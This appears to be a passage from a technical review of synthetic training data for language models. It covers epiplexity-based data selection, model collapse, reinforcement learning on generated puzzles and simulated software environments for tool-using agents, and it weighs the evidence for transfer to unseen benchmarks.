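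Researchers can estimate epiplexity as the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss. Suppose a network reads five stretches of text, each a million tokens long, with average losses of 7, 5, 4, 3.5 and 3. If its final loss is 3, the area is 7.5 million. Noise might give a loss of 10 throughout, for an area of zero. A repeated phrase might give losses of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, for an area of 1 million.

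Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used this measure to choose training data. Their selection method fits a curve to the loss on each source of text:

loss = ε + β n^(−α)

where n is the number of tokens seen from that source and ε is the lowest loss it can reach. If sources do not affect one another, the expected gain in epiplexity from another token is α × (loss − ε). The method therefore samples more often from sources where the loss is still well above its floor and falling quickly. The full version also estimates how much each source helps with the others.

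The evidence that selecting data by epiplexity improves transfer is modest. Across five sources in the Pile, epiplexity correlated at 0.88 with average accuracy on other tasks, but five sources is a very small sample. Models with 1.3 billion weights averaged 43.3% on ten tasks when their data was selected by epiplexity, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier selection method and 42.2% for sampling in proportion to source size.

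Su and colleagues also used epiplexity to train a text generator. Both the generator and the learner started as copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After each update to the learner, the generator received a reward equal to the fall in the learner's loss on all the text generated so far. A reward based only on the latest batch led the generator towards near-random text, while one that favoured low perplexity led to heavy repetition.

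Su and colleagues tested the learners on seven tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, after further training on labelled examples for each task. The learners averaged 76.7, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2. Learners trained on text from an untrained copy of the generator averaged 76.0, so most of the gain did not depend on epiplexity. One task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, accounts for 2.2 points of the 2.8-point gain, and the original model's score on that task varied greatly between runs. They describe the GLUE results as preliminary.

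Mixing generated and real text gave the best GLUE averages, with mixtures of 25% and 50% generated text both scoring higher than either kind alone. The study does not establish why. Training on generated text alone raised the learner's perplexity on real text from 24.7 to 27.4, and including real text may limit this increase. The real text came from a recreation of GPT-2's training data, so training on more of it may also have added little. Kang and colleagues' 30% falls within this range, but the two studies used different generators and tests, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

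The result depended on what the generator had already learned. When both networks started with random weights, epiplexity-guided training left the GLUE average almost unchanged. Jiang and colleagues' networks also started with random weights, but the structure in their data came from hand-written programs.

### Self-generated practice for vision-language models

In *SIMIT*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) tested self-generated data on a model that can interpret and create pictures. Given a test question without its answer, the model writes similar questions with answers and describes a picture to support each one. It then creates the pictures, using a drawing program for charts and diagrams. After checking that each picture matches its description, it discards examples that seem too easy or too hard. The remaining examples serve as extra training data or as worked examples in the prompt.

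In SIMIT, the answer comes before the picture, so the model can create a correct example even when it can't solve the original question. An outside evaluator judged 12% of SIMIT's answers wrong, compared with 33% to 38% for methods that train a model on its own predictions.

SIMIT's best version improved scores by an average of 7.2% relative to the original model across 17 benchmarks. However, the model was given the test questions when it generated its training data, so the data was targeted at these benchmarks. The gains were also uneven. In the version that only trains on the examples, the score on one benchmark of questions requiring outside knowledge rose from 37.6% to 54.2%, which accounts for about 40% of that version's average gain.

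Kaya and colleagues also tested whether training a model for one benchmark improved its results on others. The average relative gain was 4.3% on benchmarks in the same domain, such as two sets of questions about photographs, and 0.5% across domains, such as from photographs to documents. The 0.5% average could include losses on some benchmarks. The gap between the two averages suggests that most of what the model gained was specific to a type of picture, question or answer format.

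### Model collapse

In model collapse, where successive models train only on earlier models' output, rare content disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains a certain phrase, and a generator that reproduces these frequencies exactly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that none of them contains the phrase. If that happens, the next generator cannot recover the phrase if it learns only from those documents.

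The usual reply is that developers can keep the real data and add generated data to it. A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose each "model" estimates the average of n numbers with variance σ², then generates n new numbers around its estimate with the same variance. If every generation sees only the newest numbers, the sampling errors add up, and the expected squared error after k generations is

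k σ² / n

If every generation sees all the numbers so far, the newest batch makes up only 1/k of the data. Its sampling error shifts the estimate by 1/k as much, so the expected squared error is

(σ² / n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds 1.65. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times its original size in the first case and about 1.6 times in the second. Keeping the real data prevents the error from growing without limit, but adding generated numbers never makes the estimate better than one based on the real data alone. Any improvement must come from something this example leaves out, such as clearer wording, a check on correctness or a generator with additional knowledge.

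Some researchers have argued that even one round of training on synthetic text can do harm. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing as little as 1% of a small model's training data with synthetic text caused collapse. In their own single-round study, they saw no such damage from rewritten pages. Synthetic textbooks led to higher losses, broadly as predicted, but a mixture containing one-third textbooks eventually did better than web text alone, so synthetic text is not necessarily harmful.

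SynPro ran for three rounds and kept both the real documents and the earlier generated ones. It closed 79% of the gap between training on repeated real text and training on new real text, but only 57% when Yu and Xiong discarded the earlier generated text at each round. This supports keeping the earlier text, although discarding it also made the training set smaller and less varied. SynPro's text was still slightly more predictable than the real documents, and three rounds are too few to show whether that difference would keep growing.

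## Does training on generated puzzles improve other reasoning?

Training on generated puzzles can raise a language model's scores on logic and mathematics tests it did not train on. The gains vary widely between models, and there is little evidence that they extend to tasks unlike mathematics, logic and code. Most of the models tested are small, with fewer than 10 billion weights.

### From a puzzle to a weight update

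In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write hundreds of puzzle environments, each a short Python program. One of them poses grid-path puzzles and works as follows:

- The instance generator fills a square grid with random whole numbers from 1 to 9.
- The difficulty setting, from 1 to 5, determines the size of the grid. A puzzle of difficulty 2 has four rows and four columns, and each further level adds one of each.
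- The question template puts the grid into a fixed text, which asks for the lowest total cost of a path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down.
- The verifier reads the number in the model's answer and compares it with the true lowest cost.

At difficulty 2, the generator might produce this grid:

```
2 7 3 1
5 1 8 4
3 6 2 9
1 4 7 2
```

A solver that always steps to the smaller neighbouring number gets a total of 2 + 5 + 1 + 6 + 2 + 7 + 2 = 25. The best path runs down the left side and along the bottom, and totals 24. This grid has only 20 possible paths, while a grid of difficulty 5 has 924. The verifier finds the answer by working out the route with the lowest total to each square in turn, which is trivial for a program but laborious in words. A Sudoku verifier can check a solution without computing one itself.

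For the training itself, He and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly released model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it followed the required layout and passed the verifier, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same question:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

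Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are "24" and the rest are wrong. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. (Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.) The update makes every token in the correct answers more likely, including the reasoning before the number, and every token in the wrong answers less likely. To keep the change small, the algorithm stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 28%, and stops lowering it once it has fallen by 20%. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that reaches 24 through two errors that cancel out gets full credit.

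If all 16 answers to a puzzle are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Training therefore needs puzzles that the model solves on some attempts but not all.

### Reasoning Gym

The Reasoning Gym library contains over 100 hand-written puzzle generators with verifiers. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained two models on the library's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks, then tested them on two established benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder, competition-style problems).

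| Model | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.5% | 58.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 45.1% | 46.2% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

The standard error is about 0.7 points for each MATH score and about 1.2 points for each GSM8K score. Only Qwen's 9.7-point gain on MATH is clearly larger than chance would produce. Llama's 1.1-point gain on MATH and both models' 0.5-point gains on GSM8K are within the margin of error.

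Training on one category of puzzle also helped with others. After training on algorithmic tasks, Qwen's accuracy rose from 24% to 53% on algebra and from 1% to 23% on geometry. Training on games raised its algebra accuracy to 46%. A few scores fell slightly, such as those on ARC (a set of visual pattern puzzles) after training on algebra or games. All these categories come from one library and share a style of question, so moving between them is a much smaller shift than moving to an outside benchmark.

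### ReSyn

Writing puzzle generators by hand limits how many there can be. SynLogic, an earlier collection, has 35 tasks. He et al. automated the work, starting from about 100 short topic keywords such as "Graph Coloring" and "Date Calculation". For each keyword, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote eight puzzle generators, called environments. The same model evaluated them and revised the ones that failed. The researchers then kept only environments where Claude's success rate fell as the difficulty setting rose, which removed puzzles that were trivial, impossible or unaffected by the setting. They used the remaining 418 environments to generate 16,000 training puzzles.

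| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After training on ReSyn |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (23 kinds of reasoning task) | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BBEH (harder versions of the BBH tasks) | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 (a mathematics contest) | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The 27% relative improvement on BBEH is less impressive than it sounds, because it only raised the model from below to slightly above 13.1%, the score for always giving the most common answer for each task. Still, the gain was spread across several tasks, with the trained model doing significantly better on six of the 23 and significantly worse on one. On AIME, the gain is a little over one problem out of 30.

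He and colleagues used BBH to choose training topics, so it was not a wholly unseen benchmark. They showed a language model one problem from each BBH task and asked for related keywords. They argue that phrases of one or two words are unlikely to leak any questions. This is a good answer to the worry about copying, but BBH still influenced which skills the training covered. For example, one keyword was "Dyck Words", which are strings of balanced brackets, and one BBH task is about completing such strings. The same problem affects BBEH because its tasks test the same skills. GSM8K and AIME were not used to choose the topics, so results on them are better evidence of transfer.

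The trained model also scored well above SynLogic's reported 66.5% on BBH. That comparison is unreliable because SynLogic's developers used a scoring program that often failed to find the answer in a model's output. When He and colleagues fixed the prompt and the scoring, the untrained Qwen model's score rose from 62.7% to 70.4% in a test with three worked examples. SynLogic's score may be too low for the same reason.

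### Does it help to have more environments?

He et al. tested this by holding the number of puzzles at about 16,000 and varying how many environments they came from. The trained model scored 75.2% on BBH with 400 environments, 69.9% with 100, and 71.2% with 25. They conclude that a large collection of tasks is crucial. However, the score fell between 25 and 100 environments, so the number of environments can't be the only cause. The particular environments drawn and random variation in a single training run may account for several points.

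*SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides more consistent evidence. The researchers built environments from programming-contest problems, which come with correct solutions. A language model writes a program that generates random inputs of a chosen size, and running the existing solutions on these inputs gives the answers. The model being trained receives an input, such as a list of numbers, and has to work out the output by reasoning in text, without writing code. The researchers discarded problems on which independent solutions disagreed or the outputs hardly varied, which left 2,739 environments.

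SCALER adjusts the difficulty of each environment during training:

new difficulty = old difficulty + β × (accuracy − target accuracy)

With β at 2 and a target of 50%, an environment's difficulty rises by 0.5 if the model solves 75% of its current puzzles. A difficulty of 2.3 means that three puzzles in ten come from level 3 and the rest from level 2. When an environment stops getting harder, the program swaps it for another and may bring it back later. For both models the researchers trained, accuracy rose steadily as the number of environments increased from 8 to 64, 512 and 2,739.

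They also compared SCALER with two sets of ordinary mathematics problems and with RLVE, an earlier collection of hand-built environments. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Training | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | BBEH | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 51.6% | 8.1% | 35.9% |
| DeepMath (mathematics) | 86.6% | 68.0% | 12.8% | 51.1% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 86.2% | 69.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
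| RLVE | 84.8% | 69.9% | 16.5% | 53.5% |
| SCALER | 84.4% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 54.3% |

Every kind of training raised scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, by a large and nearly equal amount. This is probably partly because training started from a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions, so any reinforcement learning could teach it to answer questions properly. Training on SCALER led training on ordinary mathematics problems by two to three points on average.

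Even this lead may not be robust. With the smaller model, SCALER averaged 40.2% and DeepMath 39.1%. When Xu and colleagues made SCALER quicker or slower to retire environments that the model always failed or had mastered, its average fell to 38.9% or 38.1%. They describe the method as insensitive to these settings, but both averages are below DeepMath's.

### Games against mathematics and code

GlyphBench consists of over 360 game tasks, including mazes, arcade games and dungeon exploration, presented as grids of text symbols. The model chooses a named action, sees the new grid and chooses again, rather than giving a single answer. In *GLYPHBENCH*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these tasks. They trained two more copies with the same method, one on 100 difficult mathematics problems and one on 100 coding problems. All three models then attempted each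 of 3,100 Reasoning Gym problems three times.

| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Code | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Training on games led training on mathematics by 1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.0. This interval accounts only for the choice of test problems. The researchers trained each model once, and a second run could easily change a lead of this size. The ranking also depends on the limit on answer length, which was about 32,000 tokens for these scores. With limits of 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, training on mathematics gave the best results, and at 16,000 the difference was inconclusive.

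The comparison also favours games because the mathematics and code models saw the same 100 problems repeatedly, while each game can produce new levels. A larger set of mathematics problems might have reversed the result. Reasoning Gym itself contains games, but training on GlyphBench also improved accuracy on the 23 tasks outside that category, from 48.5% for the untrained model to 58.1% at the 8,000-token limit.

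The gains did not extend to benchmarks less like puzzles. On recent mathematics contests, the model scored 78.6% before training on games and 78.4% after. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model must repair real software over many steps, its score fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, and on a harder set of such tasks it rose from 8.0% to 8.9%. Neither change on the software tasks is statistically clear.

### Losses outside the trained domains

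*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence least favourable to transfer. It compared 18 openly released models with the models they started from. Other developers had trained the 18 with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics or code. Across 16 benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere.

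Results varied widely around these averages. One coding model with 7 billion weights gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it, while a version with 14 billion weights gained about 25 points in both. Of the 18 models, 12 did worse outside their training domains, but eight also did worse inside them, so some of these models may just have been trained poorly.

The 18 models differed in data, methods and starting points, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems, using the same algorithm and settings. One copy trained on mathematics, one on code and one on "knowledge-intensive" questions from other subjects. The researchers first removed overlaps between the training problems and the test sets.

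| Trained on | Mathematics tests | Code tests | Law, medicine, finance and fact-checking tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Better | Better | Worse |
| Code | Less transfer than from mathematics to code | Better | Worse |
| Knowledge-intensive questions | Better | Little change | Worse |

None of the copies improved significantly on its two untrained domains combined. The copy trained on mathematics, for example, gained 3.1 points on mathematics but lost 1.8 on the other two domains. A different reinforcement-learning algorithm gave nearly the same result. The gap between trained and untrained domains grew during the first pass through the data, then levelled off.

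Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and code both require exact steps in a fixed order, whereas a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence. They suggest that the looser kind of reasoning includes the stricter kind, which would explain why training on knowledge-intensive questions helped with mathematics. This explanation is hard to accept without more evidence, because the same training made the model worse at knowledge-intensive questions. Poor training data or unreliable scoring could also account for that decline.

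Scores on some of these tests may be unreliable. One finance model fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, where the answer is always yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would score far higher than either, so the scoring program probably could not read most of the answers, and the fall may not reflect worse medical reasoning.

These results don't directly contradict the puzzle experiments. Hu and colleagues trained on existing mathematics, code and knowledge datasets, not generated puzzles. The puzzle studies mostly tested mathematics and logic, where the pattern Hu and colleagues found predicts transfer. The main exception is SCALER's gain on MMLU-Pro, but training on mathematics also produced most of that gain. Few studies have tested whether training on puzzles would cause the same losses in law or medicine.

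### Did the models only learn how to answer?

Some of these gains may come from learning the required answer format. Reasoning Gym's training gave a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.2 for correct formatting, and Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the rapid early rise in reward to formatting. Their test scores count only correct answers, but a scoring program may miss a correct answer in an unexpected format.

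He and colleagues guarded against this by starting from a model that already followed instructions and by accepting several forms of each answer. Even so, their lead on BBH shrinks when the prompt contains worked examples:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Before training | After training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.9% | 75.2% | 9.3 points |
| 1 | 67.1% | 71.9% | 4.8 points |
| 3 | 70.4% | 73.2% | 2.8 points |

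A few examples in the prompt could therefore have taught the original model part of what it learned from training, such as how to approach a familiar type of problem. They could not have provided the whole benefit, because the trained model did better with no examples than the original did with three. He et al. suggest that the gap may also shrink because copying the style of the examples works less well for the trained model than reasoning in its own way.

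Length limits can have a similar effect. Before training on games, 22.6% of Qwen3.5-4B's answers to Reasoning Gym problems ran into the 32,000-token limit. Afterwards only 6.5% did, and the average answer was about a third shorter. This 16-point drop is more than twice the gain in accuracy, so finishing within the limit could explain much of the improvement. The mathematics contests allowed answers twice as long and showed no gain, which is consistent with this explanation. As Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out, training on mathematics and code also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so finishing more answers can't by itself explain the differences between the three kinds of training.

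### Random rewards and contaminated tests

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported that training with random rewards substantially raised a Qwen2.5 mathematics model's score on MATH problems but did not help Llama models in the same way. They suggested that the training strengthened useful behaviours learned in pretraining, such as writing out code while reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposed contamination as the cause, because Qwen2.5 could complete many MATH questions from their opening words, which suggests that it had seen them in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards gave reliable gains.

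Reasoning Gym's one clear gain on an outside benchmark was for a Qwen2.5 model on MATH, while Llama hardly improved. The same Llama model did improve when Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train it on real mathematics problems, gaining 6.5 points on mathematics tests and 1.4 on others. Llama may therefore have learned little from the generated puzzles, and Qwen's gain on MATH may come partly from its pretraining. A run with random rewards on the same puzzles would help to separate the effect of the puzzles from that of pretraining.

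ReSyn partly answers this objection. It included a second copy of the model, trained using answers that Claude had worked out in words, which are more often wrong than a program's. That copy scored 68.8% on BBH, while the copy trained with verifiers scored 75.2%. If any reward were enough, reward quality should not have mattered this much. On BBEH, however, the two copies scored almost the same, at 14.3% and 14.6%.

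He and colleagues also checked for overlap between their puzzles and GSM8K by comparing short descriptions of the problems. The average similarity was 0.36, and even the closest 1% of pairs reached only about 0.58, while descriptions of essentially the same task usually score 0.8 or more. Copying from the generated puzzles is therefore unlikely. However, the check can't show whether Qwen2.5 was pretrained on GSM8K or AIME problems. If it was, training on the puzzles may have made it better at using what it had memorised.

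### Sharpening or new skills

A further dispute is about whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new or only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@128 of about 92%. Training that raises its success rate to 60% looks like a huge improvement on a single attempt, although the model could already find the solution nearly always if given enough attempts. This effect, called sharpening, is useful to anyone who wants one reliable answer, but it doesn't give the model a new ability.

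*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises conflicting findings. Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models matched or beat them when both had many attempts. This suggests that training had only sharpened abilities the base models already had. A study of ProRL, a longer training method, reported progress on puzzles where the base model did poorly, including some from Reasoning Gym.

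To test whether a model can gain new skills, Sun and colleagues needed problems that it could not have learned in pretraining. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots that carry strips of coloured tape, and invented a small programming language for its solutions. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end and send the robot along different routes. In one family of problems, the program must accept only robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

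Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each. Ordinary RLVR also failed, because every answer earned zero and every advantage was therefore zero. The researchers then trained in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of test cases a program passed. This gave partly correct programs some credit, though fewer than 1% passed every test.
2. The reward then changed to 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. For about 450 more steps, success stayed below 1%. It then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

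Grokking is a sudden improvement after a long period without visible progress. The trained model solved each of 100 new problems from the same family within 128 attempts.

This is strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can only sharpen abilities a model already has. Sampling more answers from the original model would not have been a practical way to find the solutions, even if its success rate was tiny rather than zero and it already knew the individual operations. Random rewards and contamination are also poor explanations, since the verifier ran every program and the language was new.

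The method failed on a harder Manufactoria family, where partial credit rose slightly and then stalled, and no program ever passed every test. Practice on easier problems could replace partial credit, but only if the problems had the right structure. Practice on matching repeated patterns prepared the model for the pattern-finding family, but similarly difficult practice on comparing numbers did not.

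Learning a new skill is also different from transferring it. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating boxes. It had 6,000 basic problems, each involving one complication, and the researchers then tested several kinds of shift:

| Test | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|
| New basic problems | 70–85% |
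| Easy variants | 50–75% |
| Medium variants | 15–50% |
| Hard variants | Under 10% |
| Two familiar complications combined | 60–70% |
| Special cases that need a different approach, such as perfectly repeating paths | Near 0% |

Before training, the model solved almost none of the combined problems. Its later success may be specific to programming, where a solver can join two working pieces of code. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found much weaker transfer to combinations of skills on mathematics problems.

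## Do agents trained in simulated software succeed on unseen benchmarks?

Training in generated software usually raises small models' scores on public tests of tool use, but other researchers have not reproduced some of the largest gains. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling software tools and reading the results. Its early mistakes change the situation it faces later, which cannot happen when a model trains on single-answer puzzles.

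### What a synthetic software environment contains

An environment that imitates an online shop might have these parts:

- A database holds the customers, products and orders.
- A set of tools lets the agent look up an order, cancel it or issue a refund. The agent has no other way to read or change the database.
- A task tells the agent what to do, such as "Cancel order 1042 and refund the customer".
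- In some environments, a second language model plays the customer and answers the agent's questions.
- A final-state check compares the database before and after. It confirms that order 1042 is cancelled, that one refund of the right amount exists and that no other order has changed.

A language model can write all of this. In a project called Agent World Model, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-5 to generate 1,000 environments, none with a simulated user. The procedure was:

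1. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, write 1,000 descriptions of applications, leaving out near-duplicates and sites that mainly display content.
2. Write ten tasks for each application.
3. Design a database that supports those tasks and fill it with sample records. A task about cancelling orders, for instance, needs a table of orders with a status column.
4. Specify the tools, then write the code that runs them.
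5. Write a check for each task.

When code failed to run, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again, up to five times. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and 100 environments cost about $57 to generate. GPT-5.1 examined a sample of 100 environments and found at least one bug in 74. It judged that bugs made 14% of the tasks impossible.

### Agent World Model's results

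Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning on 526 of the environments, which contained 3,315 tasks. The reward was 1 for completing a task, 0.1 for partly completing it, and −1 for a badly formed tool call, which also ended the attempt.

The models were tested on three benchmarks that were not used to generate the environments. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. In τ²-bench, the model serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. MCP-Universe connects the model to real services, such as maps and financial data, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking language models to tools.

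| Model size | BFCLv3 before | BFCLv3 after | τ²-bench before | τ²-bench after | MCP-Universe before | MCP-Universe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 54.9% | 64.5% | 15.8% | 22.6% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| 8 billion | 53.8% | 65.9% | 26.4% | 33.5% | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| 14 billion | 61.3% | 70.2% | 36.7% | 39.0% | 8.4% | 12.3% |

All nine overall scores rose, but some gains were very small. The MCP-Universe percentages imply a test of 179 tasks, which would mean the smallest model solved 12 tasks instead of 11. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on tasks that need few tool calls and only 1.1 points on the hardest group.

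Some scores within the benchmarks fell. The 8-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 76.4% to 70.8% in BFCLv3's hallucination category, which tests whether a model avoids calling functions that don't fit the request. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward caused this by encouraging tool use and penalising refusals. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on τ²-bench's retail tasks fell from 65.4% to 63.6%.

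Two other teams later tested the released models alongside their own, in *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project despite its similar name. Neither team found a large overall gain on function calling. In *EnvFactory*, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 85% to 86% on BFCL's single-turn tasks and from 33.5% to 40.8% on its multi-turn tasks. *Agent-World* used a newer version of the benchmark, on which the 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.4% before training and 40.0% after.

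On τ²-bench, the EnvFactory team found that training lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 32.3% to 28.4%, while Dong and colleagues found that it raised the score from 26.2% to 34.4%.

The command format may explain much of the original gain on BFCLv3. Wang and colleagues had every model use its tools through two general commands, one to list the tools and one to call them. Only the trained models had practised these commands. In this format, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored only 61% on BFCLv3's simplest group of tasks, well below the 85% that the EnvFactory team measured on single-turn tasks. Both re-testing teams had competing methods to promote, but neither had a stake in the untrained model's score.

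The 4-billion-parameter model's gains also depended on how much of its own history it saw. In the main experiment, it saw only its most recent steps during both training and testing. Wang and colleagues also trained and tested another copy with full histories. That copy scored 55.4% on BFCLv3, 15.9% on τ²-bench and 6.1% on MCP-Universe, almost the same as the untrained model.

### Number, variety and realism

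Scores tend to rise with the number of training environments. Wang and colleagues found that training the 4-billion-parameter model on 10 environments made it much worse, while 100 brought substantial gains and 526 brought more. The EnvFactory team saw BFCL multi-turn scores rise as they increased the number of environments from 50 to 75 and then 85. When Dong and colleagues went from no environments to 1,978, the average score over four groups of tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%.

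None of these experiments clearly isolates the effect of the number of environments, because more environments usually bring more tasks. Ten of Agent World Model's environments contain at most 100 tasks in total, so the poor result could come from repeating too few tasks. In their puzzle study, He and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the number of puzzles fixed.

The *Agent-World* curve has two further weaknesses. The web search score alone rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for half of the average gain. The curve's starting point also matches the scores of the untrained Qwen3-8B, but the finished model had been trained to imitate 40,000 examples from ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 before reinforcement learning began. Some of the rise may therefore come from those examples.

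Comparing the projects does not settle the question either. EnvFactory's 4-billion-parameter model outscored Agent World Model's on most of the EnvFactory team's tests, although it trained in 85 environments and Agent World Model's trained in 526. But EnvFactory's environments imitate real services whose documentation a search agent found online, and its models first learned from 1,622 example conversations. The 8-billion-parameter model's τ²-bench score rose from 32.3% to 33.7% when training included this first stage, but fell to 29.1% with reinforcement learning alone. Even the full training lowered the model's score on telecoms tasks from 21.9% to 13.2%.

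Dong and colleagues report the largest gains, in tests on 23 benchmarks that include coding, web search and mathematics. Their 8-billion-parameter model's score on MCP-Mark, a test of work with services such as GitHub and Notion, rose from 2.4% to 8.9%. Its average on τ²-bench rose from 26.2% to 54.6% across the retail, telecoms and airline tasks. The paper gives the trained model's average as 61.8%, which matches the average of the retail and telecoms scores alone. On one group of simple function calls, the model's score fell from 90.2% to 83.3% after training.

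None of these projects changed how varied the environments were while keeping their number fixed. The evidence on realism is better, because Wang and colleagues compared working software with an imitation. The imitation used the same tasks and tools, but GPT-5 made up each tool's response, so no code ran and no database changed. In separate experiments, Wang and colleagues kept the working code and changed only how they judged success. The table shows their results averaged over the three model sizes.

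| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 26.3% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5 invents the tools' responses | 58.6% | 25.5% | 7.6% |
| Working code, judged from the transcript | 57.6% | 24.4% | 9.3% |
| Working code, judged by the database check | 60.2% | 24.7% | 6.7% |
| Working code, judged from both | 66.9% | 31.7% | 10.1% |

Training on working code brought little benefit when the reward was based on the transcript alone. Scores were close to those from training on invented responses, where there was no database to inspect. Much of the value of working code may therefore come from giving the judge a database to check. The three versions trained on working code had all practised the same commands, so familiarity with the format is a less likely explanation for the differences between them than for their lead over the untrained models.

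### Clear users, reliable tools and imperfect verifiers

Simulated requests are often clearer than real ones. Agent World Model's tasks state every detail the agent needs, such as a product's ID number, while a real customer might ask about "the blue one I ordered last week". The EnvFactory team made requests less explicit by removing details the agent could work out, leaving out obvious steps and adding some ambiguity.

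The team measured the effect by training models on 250 conversations with the rewriting and 250 without it. Rewriting raised overall scores on BFCL's multi-turn tasks by 0.9 points for the smallest model, 0.4 for the middle one and 1.0 for the largest. On tasks where a request lacked a necessary detail, the gains were 0.5 to 1.5 points. These differences are small enough to be noise. The benchmark's requests do not come from live customers, so vaguer training requests might help more in real use.

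Simulated tools are also more reliable than real ones unless the designer makes them fail. Agent World Model's tools failed only by accident, in about 4% of training attempts. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, built failures into their training data with a method called COVERT. It starts from simple tasks with a known correct tool call, then adds misleading extra tools, indirect requests, long and noisy outputs, and error messages. The correct call stays the same, so a program can still check the agent's call against it. When a tool returns a connection error, a small language model judges whether the agent reported the problem instead of inventing an answer.

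COVERT works like domain randomisation for robots, and it helped most with the kinds of problems it added to training. On ACEBench, another test of tool use, a 7-billion-weight model improved from 36.5% to 50.7% in the category that includes noisy and faulty outputs. A 14-billion-weight model started at 68.6% and gained only 1.8 points. The larger model also improved from 69.3% to 81.2% at recognising when no tool fits a request, a skill that Agent World Model's training had weakened.

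However, the larger model got worse at recognising when a tool does fit, falling from 83.3% to 72.2%. Those percentages would be consistent with an 18-question test, in which case the model got two fewer right. Its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell slightly, from 15.6% to 14.9%, and the smaller model's fell from 10.0% to 8.8%. COVERT's tools return prepared outputs instead of changing a database, so they give little practice with long tasks. The study reports only the combined effect of all the complications, so it doesn't show how much the tool failures contributed.

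The third gap is that verifiers can reward an agent that has not done the task. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent created a duplicate calendar event and added a session to the duplicate instead of the original. Every tool call succeeded, so a judge that read only the transcript could have accepted the work. The database check showed that the original event had not changed. Database checks can also reject an agent that has done the task. In another example, the agent succeeded but the database looked the same before and after, so a check that required a change would have failed it.

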